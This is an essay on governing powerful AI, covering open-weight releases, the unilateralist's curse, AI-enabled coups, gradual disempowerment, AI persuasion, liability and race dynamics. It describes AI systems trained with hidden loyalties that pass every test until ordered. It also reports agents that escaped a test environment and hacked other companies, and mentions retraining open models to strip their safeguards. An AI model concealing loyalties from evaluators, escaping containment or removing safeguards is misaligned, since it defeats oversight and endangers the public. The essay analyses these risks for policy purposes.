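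Nobody can opt out of a camera in the street, so a city's decision about police use of facial recognition binds everyone there, although another city may decide differently. If the two cities' police forces pool their databases, their policies are no longer fully separate. Officials could also use surveillance against people campaigning to end it, which would make the decision harder to reverse.

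The decision whether to build superintelligence is the clearest example of one that binds everyone. If superintelligence escaped human control, countries that had voted against building it would suffer too. A decision not to build it also binds everyone, because people who hoped it would cure diseases must go without those cures. Some decisions about how to use superintelligence could be left to each group, as when groups with different values settle different galaxies. But someone would first have to decide whether to build it and who would control it.

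### Releases that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because people used the model through the company's own service, but it could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Users can turn off such a model's filters and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and they have already produced thousands of text models altered in this way. People who never download the model may still be harmed by what others do with it, and those who opposed its release cannot reverse it.

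Supporters of open weights reply that withholding a model also affects other people. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by many technology companies, concedes that developers lose control of published weights. But it argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the large companies behind the letter have business interests in open models. Those interests don't refute their argument. It shows that secrecy also has downsides for everyone, but not that one developer should weigh those downsides alone.

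AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. This approach suits harms that people can correct once they notice them. If a release is irreversible, decisive evidence may arrive too late. But requiring complete proof of safety could keep useful models closed indefinitely. Casper and colleagues discuss releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans.

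Publishing a model can become a shared decision as models grow more capable. Suppose a million people download a model and one of them wants to kill strangers. If the model can only help him write threatening letters, the police can probably deal with him. If it can help him make a pathogen, publishing it endangers people in countries that had no say. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so governments may have about that long to prepare after a closed model first becomes dangerous.

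Chinese developers have begun to treat hacking ability this way. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, and the Chinese government has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

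Moonshot, another Chinese developer, removed hacking-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The company reported that the model scored 81.0% on its own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions, but nobody had independently verified the results. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, in the Indian Express, quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit rises whenever another company extends the frontier. Even with the precautions, K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than its predecessor.

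Better defences can make it easier again to leave a decision to each group. Before releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3, Z.AI warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Once an organisation repairs those weaknesses, other people's use of the model threatens it less.

A harmless technology can also remove people's freedom to refuse it. In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers cites the social critic Ivan Illich, who argued in the 1970s that cars produced sprawling cities in which people could no longer walk where they needed to go. Similarly, if clinics and banks each decided separately to deal only with AI agents, their combined choices would leave a family little freedom to avoid AI.

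### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who share the same values will take too many risks if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who each want a project to go ahead only if it serves the common good. Each estimates its value with some error, and the most optimistic agent acts. If each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful project, and their errors are independent, the chance that it goes ahead is

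1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

For five developers who are each wrong 10% of the time, this is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. If a majority must agree, at least three developers have to make the same mistake, and the chance falls to

10*p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + 5*p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>5</sup> = 0.9%.

Requiring unanimity would make a harmful project even less likely, but it would also stop many good ones. If each of five developers has a 90% chance of approving a good project, it goes ahead about 99% of the time under majority rule but only 59% of the time under unanimity. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic agent now decides. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

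These figures, like the earlier ones for three oversight bodies, assume independent errors. Suppose instead that half of each developer's errors come from a flaw that misleads all five at once:

| Approval needed from | Harmful project goes ahead, independent errors | Good project goes ahead, independent errors | Harmful project goes ahead, half of errors shared | Good project goes ahead, half of errors shared |
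|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | over 99.9% | 27.5% | 95.0% |
| At least three of five | 0.9% | 99.1% | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59.0% | 5.0% | 72.5% |

Shared errors make the five developers behave more like one, so the choice of rule matters less. If they shared every error, all three rules would let through 10% of harmful projects and 90% of good ones. If commercial pressure led each developer to approve most harmful projects, majority voting would let through even more of them than a single developer would, as the jury theorem implies. A harmful project could also be proposed repeatedly. At the original 10% error rate, ten separate majority votes would give it about an 8% chance of passing at least once.

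Developers could also protect themselves without a vote. A cautious developer would reason that its decision matters only when everyone else has declined, which is evidence against going ahead. In one version of the model, two agents should act only if the project looks better than neutral by about half the typical size of their errors, and four should require twice that margin. But this works only if all the developers show the same restraint. American microbiologists did so in 1974, when they agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could settle the safety questions together. The moratorium held until a conference agreed on guidelines the next year.

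Who votes also matters. A vote among only those who can build a technology can leave out developers who thought it too dangerous and so never acquired the ability to build it. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a case in which two of three agents favour a project, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They suggest that letting everyone affected vote might be morally better.

Their model covers mistaken judgements, but differences in values have a similar effect even when everyone agrees on the dangers. In that case, a majority vote could stop the most reckless developer, but there would be no mistake to correct. A vote among five companies also has little claim to be fair when the result affects billions of people.

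A rule against acting alone might also have silenced people who turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels more readily than harmful ones, and that many outsiders might have voted for the leak. An engineer who reveals that a company hid a failed safety test could likewise argue that the wider public would support the disclosure, but this argument is much weaker for an engineer who publishes a dangerous model's weights without asking anyone.

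### A common authority with a short list of powers

National laws can move the unilateralist's curse from companies to countries, because the country that judges a project most favourably can let it go ahead. Decentralisation therefore seems to need a common authority to settle where each group's affairs end, stop groups from imposing on one another, and forbid harms that nobody could escape. A group cannot set its own boundaries, since it would have reason to draw them too widely. Even Nozick and Kukathas, who would leave communities very free, need someone to prevent conquest and protect the right to leave.

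Chalmers argues for decentralisation that keeps this common authority small. He criticises campaigners who would move power over AI to the communities it affects, because they rarely explain who belongs to a community or how to stop an articulate minority from taking it over. The small, community-owned models they favour would also need shared computing power, technical standards and a way to settle disputes about data. He thinks communities lack the resources and legal authority to arrange them by voluntary agreement.

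Chalmers prefers the tradition of Alexis de Tocqueville, who admired the overlapping associations of nineteenth-century America. Each had a limited role, so a person could appeal from one to another. For AI, he would place authority where the relevant knowledge is. Oncologists learn how to govern AI in cancer care partly by using it, so a central regulator cannot have that knowledge in advance. A licensing body could refuse to certify medical practices built on unsafe tools, and insurers could charge doctors more for ignoring professional standards. States would handle the few problems that need wider coordination, such as securing frontier model weights and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

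His example is irrigation in eastern Spain. Local associations share out the water in each canal, while a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between communities. The tribunal has met every Thursday for at least five centuries. In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw describes the general idea as decentralisation with "explicit constitutional guardrails".

Chalmers's plan suits hospitals and schools well, but it includes little on how states should agree on the thresholds or enforce them. He also concedes that no matter how many institutions oversee the use of AI, they cannot end the concentration of its development in a few laboratories. A reader of the essay objected that professionals may call a technology unsafe because it threatens their jobs, as taxi drivers might say of self-driving cars. Overlapping institutions would help, because an insurer has less reason than a driver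 to exaggerate the danger.

### Keeping the authority within its limits

An authority strong enough to stop a dangerous project could become the centre of power that decentralisation was meant to prevent. If it was created to let groups bargain safely, it could take over their power and end the bargaining. Forethought counts concentrated power among the main obstacles to moral trade.

Such powers can grow quickly. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its most capable models, and the company took them offline for everyone. OpenAI then agreed to limit its next model to customers the government had approved. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reports that the government had no settled framework for these decisions and that companies were unsure which agency was in charge. Brad Carson, who leads a political group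 that supports AI safety, thought governments should be able to recall dangerous models but called the American government's approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

Defenders of a common authority can reply that without one, the strongest company or country would set the boundaries, and nobody could make it explain its decisions. Their better reply is that an authority can have narrow powers. It could publish its capability thresholds, give reasons for each refusal, and be able to halt projects but not run its own. Officials could still abuse the power to halt projects, for example by blocking a rival's model and approving a friend's. Having five independent evaluators decide by majority vote would make that harder, and if their errors were independent, the group would also make far fewer mistakes than one official.

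The limit on what counts as a shared decision is the hardest to maintain. An official who wants more power can call almost anything a harm to others, including a religious school's AI tutor or an assistant's advice about marriage. The authority that makes shared decisions should therefore not have the final say on which decisions are shared. A separate court could require it to show that a group's choice would harm people outside the group who could not reasonably avoid the harm.

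Open-weight models give some people protection against the authority itself, because no company or government can take them back. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that users became more interested in such models after the June restrictions. A government cannot recall an open-weight model to silence its critics, but it also cannot recall one that helps someone make a pathogen. An authority could let anyone publish the weights of less capable models and require permission to publish more dangerous ones. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review seems to do the opposite. It apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, so it would examine only models that companies could still withdraw.

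## Where comparisons with constitutional government fail

A court can restrain the authority that stops dangerous AI projects only if officials obey its rulings. In established democracies they usually do, partly because a ruler who defied the courts would need help from soldiers, civil servants and taxpayers, many of whom might refuse. Supporters of democratic decision-making and of divided power both rely on this condition. They also assume that nobody can manufacture voters, that voters form their opinions largely independently of the people they judge, and that each government can repair the mistakes of the last. Powerful AI could weaken all four conditions, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

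### Rulers who need workers and soldiers

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that officials who secretly want to be tyrants can't become them because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to staff the army. Most of these people believe in democracy and would turn against a leader who abandoned it too openly. If AI systems did both jobs, a leader could rule without the consent of workers or soldiers. Alexander doubts that spreading ownership of AI would help. Even if every citizen owned an equal share of the systems that did the economy's work, whoever commanded the army could still seize power and then replace everyone else's systems.

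This is also a problem for Madison's remedy, because a court order has force only if police officers, clerks and bank staff act on it. If one person commanded the AI systems that had replaced them, the separate branches of government could keep meeting and issuing orders, but those orders would have no effect.

A wider version of the argument doesn't require anyone to plot. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), people keep a state responsive to them both openly, for example by voting, and indirectly, because the state needs their labour, taxes and military service. States expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this indirect influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

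A government's dependence on its citizens could disappear step by step. Competition would push governments to automate, since a country that kept people in charge of defence or administration might fall behind its rivals. As AI companies' profits replaced wages as the main source of tax, the government would gain less from having educated and healthy citizens. Automated surveillance would let the police predict and break up protests. AI systems would draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow, so politicians would have to use other AI systems to find out what the law requires. Elections could continue throughout. Crime might fall and public services might improve, which would give voters little reason to object while they still could.

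The argument has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. Companies have already interrupted their own work in 2026, though only briefly. States also look after many people whose labour they don't need. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who neither work nor fight, because pensioners vote and younger voters expect to grow old. Votes can therefore protect people who are not economically useful, at least while the officials and soldiers who carry out voters' decisions are human.

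### Coups without supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a faster route to the same loss of control. It warns that AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, or so powerful that whoever had sole access to them could outmanoeuvre everyone else.

A company's chief executive could replace senior engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction, then tell them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to its successor. Years later, the army might buy drones that run on one of these successors. The drones would pass every test and reveal their loyalty only when he gave the order. He would not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

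After an ordinary coup, the new ruler still has to keep his supporters content. A ruler with loyal AI systems could replace his supporters with them, and strikes or civil disobedience would no longer hurt him. Forethought thinks such a ruler might stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems pursue his goals far into the future. This requires AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and most routes to such a takeover also require armies or governments to have adopted it widely.

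### What oil wealth can tell us

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded state to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Many political scientists think oil money helps autocrats survive because it lets them keep taxes low and pay for patronage.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute this. Countries with oil may differ from countries without it in many lasting ways, so someone who simply compares them could mistake the effects of those differences for effects of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead used data going back to 1800 to see whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. They found no such pattern, and many of their estimates suggested the opposite.

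Andersen and Ross (2014) analysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* but allowed the effect of oil to change over time. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries that produced at least $500 worth of oil per person.

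Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in how Haber and Menaldo read the histories of 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Most of these had become more democratic, which Haber and Menaldo took as evidence that resources did no harm. But countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy over the same period, so the oil states may have made less progress than they would have without oil.

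The later study is more convincing because it also explains when the effect appeared. It suggests that who receives the money matters more than how much there is. As long as AI companies keep most of their profits, they resemble the foreign oil companies before the 1970s, and governments still depend mainly on ordinary taxpayers. A government that owned the leading AI project, or relied on taxes from a few AI companies, would be closer to the oil states after 1980. Plans to share AI wealth through a public fund could therefore make citizens richer while making the government less dependent on them.

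But this evidence concerns whether autocracies become democratic, not whether oil money destroys existing democracies. The United States and Canada were among the 11 significant oil producers of 1960, and both remained democracies. On the other hand, oil states still need people as soldiers, police and officials, so their history may understate what would happen to a state that could replace those people too.

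### Votes for minds that can be copied

A party cannot easily win a human election by producing more supporters, since a child born today will not vote for many years. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a digital mind could be copied as quickly as any other software, given a computer to run it on. Digital minds could soon outnumber humans, and if each had an equal vote, they would control taxes, welfare payments and property law.

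Suppose a party has 40 of 100 votes. It pays for 30 copies of digital minds that support it, and the law gives each copy a vote. The party now has 70 of 130 votes, or 54%, although nobody has changed their mind. Its opponents, who have 60 votes, could regain their majority by adding 11 copies, but the party could then add more, so the election would depend on who could afford the most computers.

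Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. If 30 of the party's supporters each made one copy, each original and copy would have half a vote, and the party would be back to 40 votes out of 100. The rule would be just as reasonable for humans if they could duplicate themselves, so it would not have to discriminate against machines.

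A rule about copies would not cover a company that designed new minds from scratch to favour its interests, because those minds would not be copies of anyone. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Both choices are troubling if the minds have interests that matter morally. A million conscious beings who shared one vote could do little to defend themselves, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that people have used similar arguments for privilege to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

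Copying AI systems matters only if they get votes or act for voters in large numbers. If every citizen had one AI delegate, as Alexander proposes, extra copies of a delegate would add no votes. The more immediate danger is in political activities without a reliable register of participants. Frazier's citizens' council would consider any AI constitution with 100,000 electronic signatures. Unless someone checked identities, a company could supply these signatures using invented people, whether or not its AI systems were conscious.

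Copies would also add little to the accuracy of a vote, because a thousand copies of one model with the same information would tend to make the same errors.

### Voters and the systems that persuade them

Elections hold officials to account only if the officials do not control what voters think of them. Politicians and newspaper owners have always tried to persuade voters, but they had to work through people with limited time and skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI has removed that limit, using four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations.

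In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with either a person or an AI system that argued for it. They did not know which they had. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, after which participants rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted to an AI system about something unrelated to politics:

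| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

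AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader said something false.

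The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers asked participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the attitude experiments. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations.

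An experiment of this kind does not measure how many votes AI would change. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with policies, not choices between candidates, and a shift of 1.9 points on a scale of agreement is not 1.9% of the vote. Participants were paid to attend to one side of an argument, whereas voters in a campaign hear from both sides, talk to people they trust and can ignore a message altogether. The data-centre ballots are a reason for caution, since technology companies and their allies lost nearly everywhere, even though their opponents thought the companies' side had spent far more. But a voter who consults an AI assistant every day may have hundreds of conversations with it before an election, and nobody yet knows whether the effects accumulate.

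If both sides had equally good AI, much of the advantage might cancel out. The companies that supplied it could still influence the result by deciding which positions their models could be used to argue for. Suppose a country held a referendum on whether to break up an AI company, and millions of voters asked that company's assistant to explain the question. The company would help shape the public's judgement of it, and a slight bias in the answers would be hard to detect. AI could instead leave voters better informed and help small campaigns compete with rich ones, but that depends on its accuracy, which varied widely between the models in the experiments.

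### Mistakes that outlast an election

Elections let voters remove bad governments, though they do not prevent them. This is enough if most of the damage can still be repaired by the next election. Suppose a harmful decision has a 5% chance of becoming permanent in each year that it stays in force. After four years, there is still an 81% chance that a new government can undo it. If the yearly chance of permanence is 30%, the chance of undoing the decision falls to 24%.

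Speed could raise the yearly chance. Forethought expects advanced AI systems to do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day. One system could then do about 120 to 1,500 years' worth in a four-year term. Politics would move more slowly, because people would still have to build factories, pass laws and argue. But a company or agency with such systems could develop weapons, gain a lead over its rivals and reorganise its own work several times before the next election, and the legislature might learn about it only afterwards.

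Some decisions become permanent because they affect who can challenge them later. A president who automated the army under his own command would have much less reason to accept defeat in the next election. Alexander points out that defenders of democracy have to succeed every time because a would-be dictator has to succeed only once. If the chance of a permanent seizure of power were 1% in each four-year term, it would be 22% over a century. The chance per term might fall as societies learned to protect themselves, but they could not learn from a failure that ended elections.

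Other decisions become hard to reverse even when nobody plots to make them so. Once AI systems run a tax office, a government that wants human officials back may have none to hire, because nobody has trained any for years. Companies that profit from automation would also use some of their wealth to oppose a reversal. Kulveit and colleagues think such changes in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another until people's loss of influence was effectively irreversible.

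The danger of constant upheaval, however, is a reason to favor stability. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars and revolutions were as frequent, relative to the pace of digital life, as they have been in human history, a person might have to live through an implausibly large number of them. They conclude that people would need an extremely stable peace and firm protection of their economic rights. But a settlement stable enough to provide these would also be hard for later voters to change if it turned out to be unjust.

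Constitutions have ways to slow decisions that would outlast a government. In Sweden, parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. A country could apply the same rule to automating its army, so that voters could reject the plan before it took effect. The rule would not work in an emergency or for a decision that a company could make in secret, and rival countries might not wait.

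### AI that refuses and AI that everyone can use

Defenders of constitutional government can reply that AI systems might guard it better than soldiers do. A soldier may obey an illegal order because he fears punishment or wants promotion. Developers could train AI systems to refuse such orders whatever the consequences to themselves, and train the systems that build later models to refuse to insert secret loyalties. Forethought recommends both, along with independent attempts to break the rules, audits of training data and code, and security that covers even a company's most senior executives.

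The easiest orders to tell an AI system to refuse are plainly illegal ones, but orders given during a coup rarely look plainly illegal at the time. A president might claim emergency powers that no court had yet ruled on, and might have used AI advisers to find the best legal argument. A system that refused every doubtful order would be useless in a real war, but one that obeyed whenever the law was unclear would help someone who planned a coup carefully.

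Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers, and wants no single person to command enough of it to stage a coup. If three independent suppliers each provided a third of the forces, someone who corrupted one supplier would still face the forces from the other two. But those forces would have to intervene to stop the coup, because a small force can win if the rest stand aside.

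The other main reply is to share access to the best AI. If only the president has it, he can use it to find gaps in the constitution, plan a campaign and stay ahead of his critics. If opposition parties, legislators and courts have equally capable systems, they can check an emergency decree for hidden powers as fast as his advisers can write it. They would need access at about the same time as the president. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a few months could be a large advantage once AI does most AI research.

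Wider access would also increase the danger that one user causes a catastrophe. But an opposition party doesn't need a model's weights or information about weapons to examine a decree. A developer could give the party legal analysis and strategic advice through a monitored service and withhold the rest. The developer would still control the service, so the party would need more than one supplier and a legal right to use them.

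A leader strong enough to stage a coup might be strong enough to remove these safeguards first. Forethought accepts this but argues that some safeguards, such as limits a supplier builds into its software, can't be removed without someone else's agreement. It also thinks leaders may never consider seizing power if no clear opportunity arises. Like Madison's factions, even ambitious leaders have a reason to support such safeguards as long as none of them has a secure lead.

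### If AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that even if AI research moves quickly, AI can be adopted only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Electricity took about forty years to produce large gains in productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades as well, especially in fields where mistakes are dangerous, and people to remain in control. Voters would then have many elections to notice problems and respond.

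Some parts of this view have held up better than others since 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI outperforms trained debaters and canvassers at changing opinions and raising small donations. This does not quite refute the prediction, because giving part of a £1 bonus to charity is a very small sacrifice, but it makes the prediction harder to rely on. Anthropic's claim that each of its models speeds up work on the next also suggests that research may not slow to the pace of other institutions, though the company was selling shares when it made the claim.

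People have adopted AI quickly where doing so is easy. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and some of them discuss politics. Replacing an army or a civil service with AI is much harder, and no country has come close to doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor's account still looks sound on this point. This slower adoption gives institutions time, but it is unclear whether they are using it well, since Congress has yet to agree on how to regulate the most powerful models.

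Slow adoption would not remove all the dangers. Persuasion requires only the chatbots people already use, and a coup might require automating only part of one army. Gradual disempowerment can happen at any speed, since it results from people handing over one task after another for good reasons. But slower adoption would give legislatures time to set limits while they can still count on people to enforce them. A law against putting the army's robots under one person's command would be much easier to pass and enforce while most soldiers were still human.

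## Where comparisons with markets fail

Markets also need certain conditions to serve people with different values. Buyers need money, and sellers must pay for the harm they cause. Careful firms must be able to survive competition from careless ones, and customers who distrust one supplier need another without the same faults. Someone must enforce contracts and protect property. These conditions hold fairly well for bakeries but may not hold for developers of powerful AI.

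### Income and influence

Most people get their influence in a market from their wages. Suppose 100 people have a combined income of 100 units. They share 60 units of wages equally, and the other 40 go to the ten of them who own all the capital, so those ten receive 46% of the income. AI then triples total income to 300 but halves total wages to 30. The ten owners now receive 273 units, or 91%, and the other 90 receive 27, down from 54. Cheaper goods might still leave the 90 more comfortable than before. But the owners could outbid them for anything scarce, such as land or the newest chips, and firms would have less reason to make what the 90 want.

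Employment figures do not yet show broad displacement of workers by AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated in 2025, using American payroll records, that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Later versions of the study reported a larger gap. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. Firms may stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone, so the decline among young workers could be an early sign of wider losses, but most people still earn their living from work.

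Current plans to spread ownership are far too small to replace wages. Even if the shares that Anthropic has pledged to a public fund were worth $100 billion, they would come to $294 for each of about 340 million Americans, and at a 4% return they would pay each person about $12 a year. At the same return, a person would need $1.25 million of capital to replace a $50,000 salary.

The form of ownership also matters. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a state fund built on oil revenue, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. People who owned shares outright would be harder to cut off, though some would sell them in a bad year and lose their influence permanently.

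### Losses larger than the company

Liability gives a firm a reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million a year, because it would go bankrupt and leave the rest unpaid.

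The developer could halve the risk by spending $2 billion a year on safety. In general, if a precaution lowers the chance of a loss *L* by *d*, a firm with assets *A* gains

*d* × min(*L*, *A*).

Here *d* is 0.5%, so the precaution prevents $5 billion of expected damage a year but saves the developer only $250 million. A developer that cares only about profit will not pay for it unless it is answerable for at least $400 billion:

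| Amount that the developer and its insurer would have to pay | What the precaution saves them each year |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $150 billion | $0.75 billion |
| $400 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion |

A company worth $2 trillion on the stock market may not be able to cover the whole loss from a disaster, because most of that value consists of profits that investors expect in the future, and it could vanish after the disaster. Nobody could sue the company if the disaster killed everyone.

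Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to victims, and an insurer that inspected the developer could charge a lower premium for safer work. With $100 billion of cover, the second row of the table would apply to the developer and insurer together, which is still not enough to justify the precaution. Insurers would also struggle to price an event that has never happened.

The American nuclear industry offers a partial model for compensating victims of an AI catastrophe. Each reactor's owner buys private insurance and must also contribute after a serious accident at another owner's reactor. Together, these sources provide about $16 billion, and the shared liability gives owners a reason to watch one another. Victims depend on Congress for anything beyond that amount, and an AI catastrophe could cause many times more damage.

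A licence doesn't depend on what a firm could pay afterwards, because a regulator can require the $2 billion precaution before training begins. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a similar system, in which regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a frontier model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compared this to the rules for aircraft and medicines, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but gave no specific thresholds. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he would also keep civil liability, so a firm that followed the rules would still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. The combination makes sense because courts can deal with ordinary losses, while licences guard against those no company could cover. But it requires a regulator that understands the models about as well as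 their developers do.

### When competition rewards haste

Two laboratories can each gain by hurrying even when both would be better off if neither did. Suppose they compete for business worth 100 units. They split it evenly if they make the same choice, but if only one hurries, it wins 80. Each laboratory that hurries also raises the risk of an accident, at an expected cost of 20 units to both of them. One laboratory's results are:

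| | Its rival is careful | Its rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | 0 |
| It hurries | 60 | 10 |

A laboratory gains 10 units by hurrying, whatever its rival does. So both hurry and end up with 10 each instead of 50, and the public suffers further harm that the table does not include. A penalty of more than 10 units for hurrying would make both careful.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other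 companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' position as the kind of trap shown in the table, and quotes Altman's remark that they might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown. He wrote that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom", and that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company with employee-level access, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the first, because some forms of coordination between companies would need government support.

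The accord that six companies signed at the White House later that month gives them little reason to slow down. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models, has an internal team check those controls, works with an outside auditor or evaluator, and makes an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that it fixes any problems. But the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, and a company that broke its promises would risk little besides its reputation. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

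Inspection may be enough to stop a race if each side would wait as long as the other did. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes a model of a two-sided race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, both sides want to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, both prefer to race, so reassurance would not help. Which case applies depends partly on how much the winner would gain and how much both would lose if AI escaped control. The column also points out that satellites could count missiles for arms-control treaties, but from outside, a data centre training an AI's successor looks like one answering questions about recipes. Any limit on the pace of AI research would therefore depend on inspectors inside the laboratories.

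### The suspicion of a cartel

Critics see the calls for coordination as leading companies trying to protect themselves. Giving his personal opinion, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned that companies were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition is driving a dangerous race but points out that Anthropic is winning it. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown than one trying to catch up.

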